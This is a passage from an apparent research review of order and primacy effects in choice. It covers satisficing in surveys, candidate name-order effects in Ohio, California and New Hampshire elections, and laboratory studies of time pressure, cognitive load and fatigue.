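Kraemer and colleagues measured three possible amplifiers: education, performance on three reasoning problems, and how much people enjoy thinking, which they used as a stand-in for motivation. None significantly changed the size of the response effects in the final survey.

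This is a setback for satisficing theory, but a smaller one than it first appears. The test pooled the two order experiments with two on acquiescence and two on "don't know" answers, so it could have missed a factor that amplifies only primacy effects. It was also imprecise. Among people seeing the questions for the first time, the estimated effect fell from 1.13 on the model's logarithmic scale for those who enjoy thinking least to 0.14 for those who enjoy it most, but with 552 respondents the analysis could not distinguish even this steep decline from no decline.

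### Fast respondents and rating scales

Online surveys record how long people take, which gives researchers a rough measure of haste. Keusch and Yan used this measure in a survey of 502 members of an Austrian online panel, reported in *Is Satisficing Responsible for Response Order Effects in Rating Scale Questions?* (2018). Participants rated two brand logos and three advertisements on a total of 55 attributes, such as "trustworthy" or "modern", using six-point scales. The scales ran from "totally applies" to "does not apply at all" for half the participants and in the opposite direction for the rest.

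Answers shifted towards the start of the scale for every attribute. In the first set of ratings, 68.0% of people chose one of the three lowest points for "trustworthy" when the scale began at the low end, compared with 32.5% when it began at the high end. Across the 55 attributes, the gap ranged from about 14 to about 36 percentage points.

Keusch and Yan classed people as speeders if they finished the whole questionnaire in under 437 seconds, which allowed 300 milliseconds per word plus a little time for looking at pictures and changing pages. About 8% of respondents were speeders. The effect was significantly stronger among them in four of the five sets of ratings, and it was also larger for speeders under almost every other definition of speeding they tried.

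Speeders cannot account for most of the effect, however. They made up 8% of the sample, so even if all of them had chosen whichever half of the scale came first, they could have produced a gap of only about 8 points, and the smallest gap was 14. Keusch and Yan found that careful respondents showed the effect too. Neither age nor education made a significant difference.

Keusch and Yan report that Malhotra, in a 2008 study of completion time and order effects in web surveys, found the strongest effects of scale direction, for certain rating scales, among people who had little education and answered quickly. In their own data, the combination of education and speed made a significant difference in only one of the five sets of ratings, and there the speeders with more education showed the larger effect.

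Rating scales may be a poor test of satisficing because their points form a sequence, which allows a competing explanation. Yan, Cernat and Keusch (2025), in *The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality*, describe anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from the first point and move along the scale until they reach an acceptable one, which tends to leave them too close to the start. Satisficing should be rarer among people who enjoy thinking, whereas earlier research links anchoring to those same people. Both explanations predict a larger effect among people who lack the relevant knowledge, and Yan and colleagues cite a 2015 telephone study by two of them that found one.

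The effect of scale direction is stronger for questions near the start of a questionnaire, when people should be least tired, which also fits poorly with satisficing. Rating scales therefore provide good evidence that order matters but weak evidence about why. Anchoring of this kind is a less likely explanation for primacy in a list of separate options, because there is no scale to move along.

In 2015, Höhne and Lenzner tracked people's eye movements over rating scales in web surveys. According to Keusch and Yan's summary, people looked at the first half of a scale more intensively than the second, and the longer they looked at the first half, the more likely they were to choose an answer from it. This fits the idea that early answers get more attention. But people also look longer at an answer they are about to choose, so the correlation doesn't show that attention came before preference.

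### A tally of 141 studies

The results are so mixed that any single experiment is a poor guide. Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, reviewed 141 journal articles from 1987 to 2015 that compared the quality of answers between groups or conditions. They counted how often researchers reported significant effects of each of the three factors in Krosnick's theory.

| Condition | Articles that examined it | Articles with a significant effect |
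|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | 78 | 58 |
| Respondent's motivation | 57 | 39 |
| Respondent's ability | 64 | 39 |

These figures cover every sign of satisficing, from acquiescence to skipped questions, and include effects in the wrong direction. Of the 33 articles that examined order effects, 22 reported at least one significant effect in the direction the theory predicts and 6 reported one in the opposite direction. The evidence on acquiescence was much weaker, with 8 of 24 articles for the theory and 6 against. Primacy and recency are therefore among the better-supported signs of satisficing, and a test that pools them with acquiescence, as Kraemer and colleagues' did, may make the theory look weaker than it is for order effects.

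Roberts and colleagues call these "main effects", although an amplifier of primacy is itself an interaction with order. What they count as interactions are cases in which two conditions, such as difficulty and ability, depend on each other. Krosnick expected such dependence. In the form that Roberts and colleagues give, with *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ as weights:

likelihood of satisficing = (*a*₁ × difficulty) / (*a*₂ × ability × *a*₃ × motivation)

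Under this formula, a given increase in difficulty adds twice as much satisficing for someone with half the ability. Of the 64 articles that examined more than one condition, 32 reported a significant interaction. Roberts and colleagues treat this as a possible challenge to the theory, and note that researchers may have found other non-significant interactions and not reported them. The claim that the conditions multiply each other's effects therefore has much less support than the claim that each matters separately, although half may not be a poor result given how large a sample is needed to detect an interaction.

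A tally of this kind gives a small study the same weight as a large one and ignores the size of the effects. Journals also prefer significant results, which inflates the count in the theory's favour. Two coders reading the same article agreed only two-thirds of the time on whether it measured motivation.

Roberts and colleagues also noted that researchers who found no sign of satisficing usually concluded that it had not occurred in their survey, and seldom that the theory was wrong. If researchers count successes as support but explain failures away, a long list of successes is weaker evidence for the theory. The six contrary results on order effects therefore deserve more attention than they would get in a simple count.

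### Answering fast and being hurried

Completion times are the closest that surveys come to evidence on time pressure, but they are weak evidence because respondents to an online questionnaire set their own pace. When fast respondents show more primacy, haste may have caused it, but satisficing could also explain their speed, since someone who stops at the first acceptable option finishes sooner even without a deadline.

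Speed may also reflect a respondent's disposition. People who care little about surveys will tend both to rush and to take the first tolerable answer. They might do the same with plenty of time, or they might read every option if the decision mattered. Speed is a noisy measure of carelessness because other fast respondents read quickly or already know what they think, and they should show little primacy. Keusch and Yan had only the total time for each questionnaire, so they could not tell which questions a speeder had rushed.

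In 1999 Knäuper reported larger order effects among older people in Schuman and Presser's experiments from the 1970s, which seemed to fit the decline of working memory late in life. Holbrook and colleagues found no such difference in the Gallup data, where recency averaged 2.07 points among people aged 65 and over and 2.21 among younger people. They suggest that the earlier difference was due to education rather than age. Older Americans in the 1970s had noticeably less education than younger ones, and by 2000 that gap had shrunk.

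Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning the condition as well as the answer order. Hamby and Taylor did this for difficulty, giving university students and paid online respondents survey formats that presumably differed in how demanding they were. Difficulty and motivation both predicted satisficing. Because they measured satisficing in general, the experiment supports the claim that difficulty leads to careless answering but doesn't show whether careless answering leads to primacy effects.

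The equivalent test for time pressure would assign deadlines at random, so that quick readers, indifferent people and well-informed people were spread evenly across the groups. Measuring how long people choose to take cannot show the effect of a deadline, so the claim that time pressure amplifies primacy effects depends on laboratory experiments in which the researcher sets the time limit.

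## Elections: name order when voters know little

An American voter may know a great deal about one race on the ballot and nothing about the next. In 1992, voters in Cleveland faced more than 40 races, from the presidency to many judgeships. Many people who turn out to vote for president also vote for judges, perhaps because they think a good citizen should complete the ballot. Where officials vary the order of the names, researchers can compare how much position affects largely the same voters when they know a lot and when they know very little.

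### Why a rotated ballot resembles an experiment

Counting how often the first name wins does not measure primacy, because voters may like that name for other reasons. On an alphabetical ballot, for example, Adams always comes before Young. Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, suggest that voters may prefer names like Adams because people tend to like their own initials and most surnames begin with a letter from the first half of the alphabet. Of the 24 earlier studies they reviewed, 18 compared positions across elections without giving different voters different orders.

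Ohio officials rotate the order of candidates' names on the ballot. For each race, they start with alphabetical order and move the top name to the bottom to make each new order, until every candidate has been first once. The first precinct on the county's list gets the first order, the second precinct gets the second, and so on. Voters in different precincts of the same city therefore choose among the same candidates on the same day, but with different names at the top.

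This procedure should produce very similar groups of precincts, even though it isn't random. When Miller and Krosnick compared the groups on turnout, registration and votes cast, only 2 of 159 tests showed a significant difference, fewer than the 8 or so expected by chance.

Because officials assign the order of names, the evidence that order matters within a given race is nearly experimental. The comparison between famous and obscure races is observational, because officials don't assign what voters know. It is still the best field evidence on whether low knowledge strengthens the order effect. In surveys, poorly informed respondents may differ from well-informed ones in many other ways. But mostly the same people vote for president and for county judge, so a difference in the order effect between those races is unlikely to come from differences in who is voting. The match is imperfect because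 some voters skip the obscure races.

### Presidents and judges in Ohio

Miller and Krosnick analysed 118 races in Ohio's three largest counties in 1992 and found that name order made a statistically significant difference in 57 of them (48%). Of the significant effects, 89% were primacy effects, and the average gap between first and last place was 2.33 percentage points. That average overstates the typical effect because it excludes differences too small to reach significance. In two-candidate races, though, three-quarters of the non-significant differences also favoured the first name, by an average of 1.14 points.

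The effect was larger when voters had less information. It was 1.34 points larger when the ballot gave no party labels, and 1.56 points larger in the races that local newspapers covered least than in those they covered most, after allowing for other features of the race. It was also larger in races that many voters left blank, another sign that people knew little. The effect was an estimated 0.32 points smaller when an incumbent was running, but this estimate was only marginally significant.

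Miller and Krosnick weakened this analysis by using the absolute size of each gap, so recency and random noise both counted as order effects. Noise is greatest in small districts, some of which had little more than 100 precincts, compared with about 2,000 in the largest countywide races. If newspapers also gave these small races little attention, noise would account for part of the link with news coverage. Noise would less easily explain the result for party labels, because the small district races were partisan and extra noise there would have hidden some of the difference.

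Name-order effects were 1.79 points smaller in races near the end of the ballot, although the theory predicts larger effects there because voters were more tired and probably cared less. Miller and Krosnick suggest that tired voters may have stopped taking the first name and started choosing at random. This would be strong satisficing, which removes primacy, but the precinct totals provide no separate evidence of it. In a simulated election that Taebel ran in 1975, the effects were instead weaker early on the ballot.

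### California's lottery and the dispute over famous candidates

Before each statewide election, California officials draw the 26 letters of the alphabet by lottery to set the order of candidates' names in the first of the state's 80 assembly districts. In each following district, the top name moves to the bottom. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, analysed 80 statewide races from 1978 to 2002.

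They mainly warn that a single draw of the ballot order can prove little. An earlier study reported a large order effect in California in the 2000 presidential election, where George W. Bush's vote share was 9.4 points higher in districts that listed him first than in those that listed him last. But with seven candidates, each was listed first in only about 11 districts, and the districts that listed Bush first also had more registered Republicans. Comparing those districts with all the others reduced the gap to about 1 point, which was not significant.

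Across all the general elections, being listed first changed Democrats' vote share by 0.05 points and Republicans' by −0.06, neither distinguishable from zero. Minor-party candidates gained between 0.2 and 0.6 points, which can be a large part of their vote when few people vote for them. In primaries, where every candidate on a voter's list belongs to the same party, Democrats gained 1.9 points and Republicans 2.2.

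Other researchers dispute the finding for major parties in general elections. MacInnis, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire*, report that after Pasek and colleagues corrected data-entry errors in the California figures and controlled for party registration, more than 93% of 402 candidates did better when listed first. This count includes minor parties, but they alone cannot explain such a high share. The two major parties usually supplied between a quarter and two-fifths of the candidates in these races, so if only half of their candidates had gained from being listed first, the total could not have exceeded about 88%. The count shows the direction of the effects but not their size.

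MacInnis and colleagues looked for name-order effects in New Hampshire, where they expected weak effects because political interest is high and general-election ballots group each party's candidates in a column. The results leaned towards primacy in 86% of 84 tests, and in 2016 being listed first gained Donald Trump 1.7 points and Hillary Clinton 1.5. The effects were larger in primaries than for minor-party candidates in general elections. They were also larger in less publicized contests and races without an incumbent. The campaigns of two New Hampshire politicians had paid salaries to Miller and Krosnick, and one of the politicians, Clifton Below, is a co-author. The paper discloses this, and the data are public, but independent replication would be welcome.

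The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The margin of error in Ho and Imai's estimates allows for a gain of almost 1 point for a major-party candidate. Even the New Hampshire figures are smaller than those researchers have found in primaries. According to MacInnis and colleagues, Grant found that every candidate he examined in the 2014 Texas primaries did significantly better when listed first, by an average of 5.3 points and by as much as 10.5.

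### Which contests show the largest effects

Firoozi and Carney (2025), in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, used California's alphabet lotteries to study about 23,000 local contests between 1996 and 2023, for offices that few voters follow. These ballots carry no party labels. The name order stays the same throughout a contest, so the study compares candidates who happened to be listed first with those who were not. Being listed first added 1.5 points on average.

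The table combines their local results with Ho and Imai's figures for statewide offices, Miller and Krosnick's for Ohio, and the New Hampshire and Texas figures from MacInnis and colleagues. The Ohio figures compare first place with last, while the California figures compare first place with all other places. The second comparison gives a somewhat smaller gap when support falls steadily down the list.

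| Contest | Public profile | Party labels that separate the candidates? | Gain from first place, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| President, three Ohio counties, 1992 (Bush and Clinton) | High | Yes | −0.4 to 0.5 |
| President, New Hampshire, 2016 | High | Yes | 1.7 (Trump), 1.5 (Clinton) |
| California statewide offices, general elections | Mostly high | Yes | 0.1 (Democrats), −0.1 (Republicans) |
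| California statewide offices, primaries | Mixed | No | 1.9 (Democrats), 2.2 (Republicans) |
| Texas primaries, 2014 | Mixed | No | 5.3 |
| California mayors | High for a local office | No | −0.2 |
| California state schools superintendent, general elections | Low | No | 2.0 |
| One Ohio Supreme Court seat, 1992 | Low | No | 1.8 to 5.0, depending on the county |
| California school boards | Low | No | 2.0 |
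| California local finance officers | Low | No | 4.1 |

Effects tend to be small where voters know the candidates or can go by party, and larger where they can do neither. The mayoral ballots in the table give no party labels, yet first place brought no detectable gain, presumably because voters already knew something about the candidates. The estimate has a standard error of 0.7 points, so a gain of about 1 point remains possible.

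A 2-point effect is small but can decide a close race. In Ohio, 4 of the 118 contests would have had a different winner under one of the possible fixed name orders. Ho and Imai found that in 7 of 59 California primaries, the gain from being listed first may have exceeded the winner's margin.

### Simulated elections with little information and with none

Real elections with obscure candidates differ from famous ones in how much voters know, how important the office is, and who runs. A simulated election can vary only the information. Kim, Krosnick and Casasanto, in *Moderators of Candidate Name‐Order Effects in Elections*, embedded one in a large national internet survey. Participants read about the policy positions of two invented candidates, whose names appeared in varying order, and voted for one. Candidates gained an advantage from being listed first, and it was larger when participants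 had less information.

The primacy effect was also larger among people who had more limited cognitive skills or put less effort into evaluating the candidates. These two results, along with the result for information, match the conditions in satisficing theory. But people brought their skills with them and chose how much effort to make, so the results for skill and effort show only association.

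The experiment also found a stronger effect among people who felt more ambivalent about their choice. MacInnis and colleagues explain that even a well-informed voter may find the arguments for and against each candidate nearly balanced, and then choose based on name order. Weak knowledge is therefore not the only cause of primacy effects, and giving people more information may not remove them if the options are hard to tell apart.

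Less information does not always strengthen primacy. In *Order effects of ballot position without information-induced confirmatory bias*, Johnson and Miles (2011) asked 720 people to vote in a mock election among six invented parties with meaningless names. Each party appeared equally often in each position. The parties listed first and last received significantly fewer votes than the others, so being first was a disadvantage. When Johnson and Miles repeated the experiment with six real British parties, they found no such bias.

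Their explanation is that primacy effects require voters to have something to think about. A voter who knows a little can usually find a reason to support the first candidate, and confirmatory bias then favours that candidate. When a name is meaningless, people have no such reasons and guess, and in this experiment they avoided the ends of the list when guessing.

This result is a problem for the simplest form of early stopping. If nothing counts against any of the parties, all six should be acceptable and a satisficer should take the first. Miller and Krosnick predicted this for voters who know nothing but feel obliged to vote. Strong satisficing, in which participants with no standard to apply choose arbitrarily, would explain the loss of primacy but not the preference for the middle, since purely random choices would have spread evenly over the six positions.

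Other experiments have found primacy among people with no information. Miller and Krosnick cite a 1974 study by Coombs and colleagues, in which people who knew nothing about two candidates strongly favoured the first. The bias weakened considerably once they learned the candidates' parties and standing in the polls. A list of two has no middle option, which may explain why the results differ between experiments. Together these experiments suggest that a little more knowledge usually reduces primacy, but they don't establish what happens when voters know nothing and the list is longer.

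### Voters with several votes

Many Californian city councils and school boards fill several seats at once, and a voter may cast as many votes as there are seats. These races allow a sharper test of early stopping. In a race for three seats, a satisficer goes down the list and votes for each acceptable candidate until the votes run out. Nobody can run out of votes before reaching the third name, so the first three candidates should do equally well, and the fourth should be the first to lose votes because of its position. In a race for two seats, the drop should come after the second name.

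California's elections from 1995 to 2008 did not follow this pattern. In races with at least two winners and two losers, candidates listed first won 6.9 percentage points more often than those listed second, with a standard error of 1.3 points. The position of the drop also did not change with the number of seats. The second candidate's lead over the third should have been larger with two seats than with three, but it was 2.7 points smaller, a difference well within sampling error.

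By contrast, people who had to name three qualities from the 1984 survey card favoured the first three places, as early stopping predicts. One difference is that the interviewers asked for exactly three, while a voter can use a single vote and move on to the next race.

That difference gives a satisficing theorist one possible answer. In four precincts of Fullerton, California, voters could choose three school board members in 2006. Among those who voted in that race at all, 66% used all three votes and about 25% used only one. A satisficer who casts one vote can stop after the first name whatever the number of seats. In the stopping model described earlier, with *a* as the probability that an option is acceptable, the drop from second to third place is (1 − *a*) times the drop from first to second:

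second minus third = (1 − *a*) × (first minus second)

Candidates in second place won 1.4 percentage points more often than those in third. If a candidate's chance of winning changes in proportion to the vote, the ratio of 1.4 to 6.9 implies that *a* is about 0.8. A minority of voters who cast one vote and find four names in five acceptable could therefore produce a pattern much like the real one. If all voters behaved this way, the overall advantage would be far too large unless they had very high standards, and then the drop after first place would be barely larger than the drop after second.

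This is not a strong defence, however. The 1.4-point difference has a standard error of 1.3, so it barely constrains *a*. Also, in Fullerton, the only non-incumbent received the largest share of the single votes, which looks more like a deliberate attempt to elect a newcomer than carelessness.

Early stopping is only one way satisficing can lead to primacy effects. Confirmatory bias and thinking less carefully about later names would also put the first candidate ahead of the second, even among people who read every name and have votes left. These processes explain the gap at the top of the list better than the results at the bottom, where the last candidate won about as often as chance would predict, while candidates in the middle won 2.5 points less often. Firoozi and Carney also found that on ballots with five or more names, the last candidate received 0.6 points more than the steady decline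 down the list would predict. Neither early stopping nor fading attention explains this increase, but it could occur if some voters start from the bottom or notice the two ends of a list more easily.

So a fixed standard and a habit of stopping early cannot alone explain the election results. This doesn't undermine the claim that people who know little are more affected by order, because that claim doesn't depend on how they reach a choice. But allowing for several ways of choosing makes the theory harder to refute and makes it harder to predict which positions will lose.

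### The importance of the office and the candidate's job

Firoozi and Carney interpret the first-place bonus as a result of voters rationally limiting their attention, putting more effort into races where a good choice matters more and information is easier to get. The bonus was 2.0 points for special districts (small local bodies such as school or water boards), 1.2 for city offices and 0.9 for county offices. It was also smaller for offices that people searched for more often on Google, ranging from an estimated 2.3 points for the least-searched offices to about zero for the most-searched.

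Satisficing would also produce this pattern, because voters are more motivated when the office is important and find the choice easier when the race is well publicized. These elections cannot distinguish between the two accounts, whose predictions differ only when people know that the order of a list is random. California chooses the alphabet for its ballots in a public random drawing, but few voters are likely to know this.

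California's ballots give voters a cue by showing each candidate's occupation, and the gain from being listed first depended on that occupation. In education contests without an incumbent, candidates with a background in teaching gained 3.2 points from being first, while others gained 1.5. In city council contests without an incumbent, candidates with experience in city government gained 3.4 points, while others gained 0.9. Across all contests, candidates who described themselves as businesspeople gained only 0.6 points.

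This counts against the idea that uninformed voters simply mark the top name. It fits Simon's version of satisficing well. If voters choose the first candidate who seems qualified, being listed first on a school board ballot will help a teacher more than a business owner. Firoozi and Carney describe the behaviour in much the same terms.

Firoozi and Carney estimate that incumbents gain 2.9 points from first place and other candidates 0.9, but this difference calls for more caution. It cannot arise in a race between one incumbent and one challenger, because whatever share one candidate gains by moving up, the other loses by moving down. It must therefore come from longer ballots, or from comparing races that have an incumbent with races that don't. The second explanation would be hard to reconcile with results from Ohio and New Hampshire, where order effects were smaller in races with an incumbent.

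### How far the evidence from ballots reaches

Most of these voters picked one name from a short list, and races with several seats still limited how many names a voter could approve. Ballots are therefore weak evidence about how people make yes-or-no judgments on each target nomination.

Rotation and lotteries also remove any link between a candidate's position on the ballot and merit. This makes the ballots good evidence of primacy, but it also means they cannot show how people treat an order that is supposed to reflect quality, such as a machine's ranking.

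A careless vote also matters less than a careless review, because a single vote almost never decides an election, while a reviewer's mistake about a target can contribute to someone's death. The higher stakes should make reviewers more careful, so they may show less primacy than voters do. The near-zero effect in mayoral races is consistent with this, but voters also know more about mayoral candidates, so that result doesn't show whether higher stakes would reduce primacy among reviewers who know little about each item.

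This evidence does not test time pressure either. Miller and Krosnick mention a 1951 mail election among American anthropologists that showed no reliable order effect, and suggest this may be because voters had plenty of time to learn about the candidates. But that time could also have left them better informed, so the effect of time pressure cannot be separated from the effect of low information.

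## Laboratory experiments with deadlines, mental load and fatigue

Laboratory researchers can assign a deadline or a distracting task at random, which avoids the main weakness of survey completion times.

The results only partly support satisficing theory. People who had to choose within about a second favoured the first of two options, while people with time to think did not. But a distracting task and tiredness each made people less likely to choose the first of five pictures. The most consistent results on haste and tiredness concern impression primacy, which is a different effect from favouring the first option.

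### Choosing within a second

Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, offered bubble gum to 207 adults sitting alone in a Boston train station. An experimenter put two similar pieces on a clipboard, one after the other, and varied which brand came first and which side it lay on. Some people had to take a piece "within one second or so", and the rest were told to think before choosing. In the hurried group, 62% took the first piece, compared with 51% of the others.

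Each brand came first about half the time, so the primacy gap was 62 − 38 = 24 percentage points with haste and 51 − 49 = 2 points without it. Haste therefore seems to have added 22 points, which would be a large amplification, but Carney and Banaji tested the two groups separately and reported no test of the difference between them. Their figures suggest that 113 people were in the hurried group, which leaves 94 in the other. With groups of that size, the standard error of the 22-point estimate is about 14 points, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in nine. The instructions also differed in more than speed, since only one group was told to think.

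Everyone saw both pieces before choosing, so early stopping cannot explain the result. Carney and Banaji attribute it to an automatic preference for whatever comes first. They tested for this with a timed sorting task, in which people respond faster when a person or thing they prefer shares a key with words like "best". In the tests, 123 participants watched two salespeople or two teams for 30 seconds each. They showed an automatic preference for the first, but reported no preference when asked directly.

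In a third experiment, 31 people saw photographs of two convicted criminals, one after the other, and associated the first more strongly with deserving parole. This fits poorly with the prediction from survey research that an early position hurts unappealing options, though a reaction-time measure from so few people is weak evidence. If the effect is real, the purpose of the choice also matters. Liking the first person more should make people more likely to choose him for release and less likely to choose him for punishment. If people instead stop considering options early, they would be more likely to choose him in both cases.

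### Three seconds for up to sixteen snacks

Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, gave 41 hungry Caltech students three seconds to choose a snack from 4, 9 or 16 that a computer had arranged at random on a screen, and tracked their eye movements. The students had already rated how much they wanted to eat each snack, and they would lose $3 if they missed the deadline.

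On average, participants looked at 3.3 snacks out of 4 but only 5.5 out of 16, so the share they saw fell from 83% to 34.5%. They chose fairly well among the snacks they had seen. They were much like the conscientious reader who has time for only some of the options, and position mattered, as expected for such a reader.

On the larger displays, the students favoured snacks in the centre rather than at the top. They had to stare at a cross in the middle of the screen before each display, and on these displays 95% of their first looks went to a central snack. The middle snack of nine was almost 60% more likely to be chosen than snacks elsewhere, and the central four of sixteen were chosen 25% more often than average. With four snacks, about half of the first looks went to the upper left, and the upper two had a small advantage of borderline significance.

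People in a hurry therefore seem to favour whatever they look at first. That will be the first entry if they read a list from the top, but it could be something else on a map or a grid of images. This can greatly affect how well they choose. When the best snacks happened to be where a student tended to look, choices scored 91% on the researchers' measure of efficiency, compared with 30% when the worst snacks were there.

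Reutskaja and colleagues had no group without a deadline, so their experiment cannot show that the deadline amplified the bias. The bias was larger with nine snacks than with four. This is expected if time pressure amplifies it, since three seconds was long enough to see four snacks but not nine. But the difference could also come from the position of the fixation cross, which lay on the middle snack in the nine-snack display and between snacks in the others.

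The eye movements also count against the strictest version of satisficing, in which people take the first snack above a fixed standard. They fitted a looser rule better, in which the students became more likely to stop looking as time passed and as the best snack they had seen improved, and then usually took that snack. People following a rule like this would still be more likely to choose snacks they see early.

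### Harder options and lower standards

A fixed standard describes people's choices better when they have minutes instead of seconds. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, asked New York University students to pick the largest amount of money from lists of 10, 20 or 40 amounts. Each amount was a sum written out in words, with either three or seven additions and subtractions. When 22 students had no time limit, they missed the largest amount in 7% of rounds with ten three-operation sums and in 65% of rounds with forty seven-operation sums.

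Another 76 students did the same task, but the computer picked a random moment within two minutes and paid them for whatever they had selected at that moment. They therefore had an incentive to select each new best sum as soon as they found it, and the sequence of selections showed when each student stopped searching. Most stopped once they had found an amount above a certain level, which was lower when the sums were harder. For lists of ten, the level was $9.54 with simple sums and $6.36 with complicated ones, although both kinds of list held the same amounts.

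These levels determine *a*, the chance that an option is acceptable in the stopping model. Caplin and colleagues drew the amounts from a known distribution, in which about 9% exceed $9.54, the level for simple sums, and 20% exceed $6.36, the level for complicated ones, so difficulty more than doubled *a*. For satisficers reading a list of ten from the top, the model then predicts a primacy gap of about 5 points with simple sums and 18 with complicated ones. The lower level for complicated sums is good experimental evidence for one link in the theory, that harder tasks make people settle for less.

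The evidence that harder sums increase primacy is weaker. Judging by the order of their selections, about 53% of the students searched from top to bottom, and these students found the best amount less often the further down it was. But Caplin and colleagues do not report whether harder sums strengthened this effect. Harder sums may also have disrupted the reading order. Later selections tended to be lower on the screen when the sums were simple, but this trend was half as steep and no longer significant when they were complicated. A low standard produces primacy only if people start at the top, so harder sums could increase primacy by lowering standards but reduce it by making people less likely to start there.

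The students raised their standards when the list was longer, from $9.54 with ten simple sums to $15.54 with forty, which the theory does not obviously predict. At the higher standard, only about 2% of amounts are acceptable, and the model's gap between first and last place falls to about 1 point. People who know that a long list probably contains something excellent may search it more patiently than a short one.

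The random cut-off gave students a reason to hurry. With ten complicated sums, they missed the best amount in 47% of rounds, compared with 24% in the experiment without a cut-off. However, the two experiments used different students, and the error rates are not broken down by position.

### Tasters who knew about wine

Satisficing theory predicts more primacy among people who know little. Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009), in *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, invited 142 people in Ontario to taste what they thought were two, three, four or five different wines. Every glass in a sequence held the same wine, so any pattern in the choices had to come from order or chance. The tasters had about 25 seconds for each glass, with a 10-second pause between glasses, and named their favourite at the end.

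The first wine beat the second and third in sequences of every length. With two wines, about 70% preferred the first. In sequences of four and five wines, the last also did better than those in the middle.

A questionnaire divided the tasters into 73 who knew less about wine and 69 who knew more. In the short sequences, the knowledgeable tasters favoured the first wine more than the others did, contrary to the theory. In the long sequences, both groups favoured the first wine, but only the knowledgeable tasters also favoured the last, which works against primacy.

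These patterns rest on very few people. For example, only 13 knowledgeable tasters tried two wines, and Mantonakis and colleagues report no test of whether the groups differed in their order effects. The wines were also identical, so experts could not use their knowledge to recognize a better one regardless of its position, as they can when the wines differ.

Their explanation is more useful than the comparison itself. They suggest that a taster remembers a current favourite and compares each new wine with it. Suppose the favourite survives each comparison with probability *r*. The first of *n* wines must survive *n* − 1 comparisons to be chosen, while the last has to win only one:

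share choosing the first = *r*^(*n* − 1)

share choosing the last = 1 − *r*

With *r* = 0.7 and two wines, the first wine gets 70% of the choices and the last gets 30%. As more wines are added, the last wine's share stays at 30%, while the first wine's falls to 49% with three wines, 34% with four and 24% with five. (Mantonakis and colleagues get a closer fit by assuming that later favourites are somewhat harder to beat.) The first wine's lead shrinks as the sequence gets longer, whereas under early stopping it grows. On this account, less knowledgeable tasters compared the later wines less diligently, perhaps because the comparisons overwhelmed them, so the late wines had fewer chances to win.

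### Remembering a number while judging lines

Having people remember a number is a standard way to impose cognitive load. Duffy, Gussman and Smith (2021), in *Visual judgments of length in the economics laboratory*, had 92 people pick the longest of two to six lines while remembering either one digit or six. Participants clicked on the letters A to F to see the lines one at a time, and could return to any line. They had 15 seconds per trial and earned more for choosing longer lines. Each person did 50 trials with each load, in random order.

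As satisficing theory predicts, the heavier load made people stop searching sooner, by about 0.4 seconds out of roughly 10, and lowered their chance of picking the longest line by nearly 3 percentage points.

Position worked in the other direction, with a recency effect for the best option. People were about 4 points less likely to choose the longest line for each place that separated it from the last letter on the screen. Load did not significantly change this effect, though the estimated recency effect was slightly larger under load. Given the margin of error, load could have helped early lines by at most about 0.7 points per place. With 9,200 trials, this null result is more informative than most from surveys.

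Stopping early could have had little effect, because people opened the longest line in 9,109 of the trials. Most of their errors came from misjudging lines they had seen. Duffy and colleagues suggest that people clicked through the letters in alphabetical order and that their memory of the earlier lines had faded by the time they chose. Fifteen seconds was also ample time for six lines, so the experiment doesn't show how the same load would affect people who were short of time.

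### Pictures, distraction and tiredness

*Order effects in choice are selectively modulated by cognitive load* (Bhui, 2022) is the most direct challenge to the idea that load amplifies primacy. Bhui expected load to reduce primacy if it came at the right moment, because people remember the first words of a list partly by rehearsing them, and distraction interferes with rehearsal.

In his first experiment, 69 Caltech students saw 36 sequences of five abstract pictures. Each picture was on screen for five seconds. In half of the sequences the students waited about six seconds between pictures, and in the other half they spent that time on a distracting task, naming the letter that comes before a given letter. They then chose their favourite on a screen that showed none of the pictures.

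During the first half of the session, the first picture got 25% of the choices without distraction and 21% with it. Bhui puts the probability that distraction lowered this share at 95%. Tiredness seems to have had a larger effect. Without distraction, the first picture's share fell from 25% in the first half of the session to 18% in the second, and Bhui puts the probability of a real fall above 99.9%. The last picture gained about 5 points over the same period, so the gap between the two shifted by about 11 points in favour of the last picture.

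A second experiment, with 113 people at Harvard, put the distraction at the end. Participants chose a picture either immediately or after about ten seconds of the letter task. The delay reduced the last picture's share of choices from 25% to 21% and may have raised the first picture's by 2 points. Load weakened whichever end of the sequence it interfered with, which we would not expect if load only made people careless.

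These results deserve real weight because the distraction was assigned to sequences at random. But in the second half of the first experiment, the estimates imply that distraction raised the first picture's share by about 4 points. Bhui suggests that the students had become used to the task, which would explain why distraction's effect disappeared but not why it reversed. The reversal may be noise. The fatigue result is less secure than its probability suggests, because everyone did the two halves in the same order, so practice or boredom could also have changed their choices. In the Harvard experiment, the first picture's share fell by only about 1 point in the later trials.

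The memory explanation also fits the results poorly. Distraction lowered recognition of the pictures from 63% to 49%, but no more for the first picture than for the others. Rehearsal may have helped students evaluate the first picture as well as recognize it, though the experiment does not show this.

### Why load can work both ways

Load is supposed to increase primacy mainly by leading people to stop early, but the students in the picture experiments could not stop early, because the computer showed all five pictures at a fixed pace. They also had to rely on memory, since the pictures were gone when they chose.

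The wine-tasting model can represent both effects of mental load. Load might blur people's memory of the current favourite, so that new options beat it more easily, or it might lead them to skip comparisons and keep the favourite by default. The first row below uses the 70% from the wine tasting, and the other two use invented figures for these effects.

| Five options in sequence | Favourite survives each new option | First chosen | Last chosen | First minus last |
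|---|---|---|---|---|
| No load | 70% | 24% | 30% | −6 points |
| Load blurs the memory of the favourite | 60% | 13% | 40% | −27 points |
| Load makes people skip half the comparisons | 85% | 52% | 15% | +37 points |

Whether mental load amplifies primacy depends on whether it does more to blur memory or to make people skip comparisons and read shallowly. If every option stays on the screen, people can look at the early ones again, so blurred memory should matter little. Skipped comparisons and shallow reading still favour the options that people consider first. Load should therefore tend to increase primacy in a list that people can see in full and read from the top.

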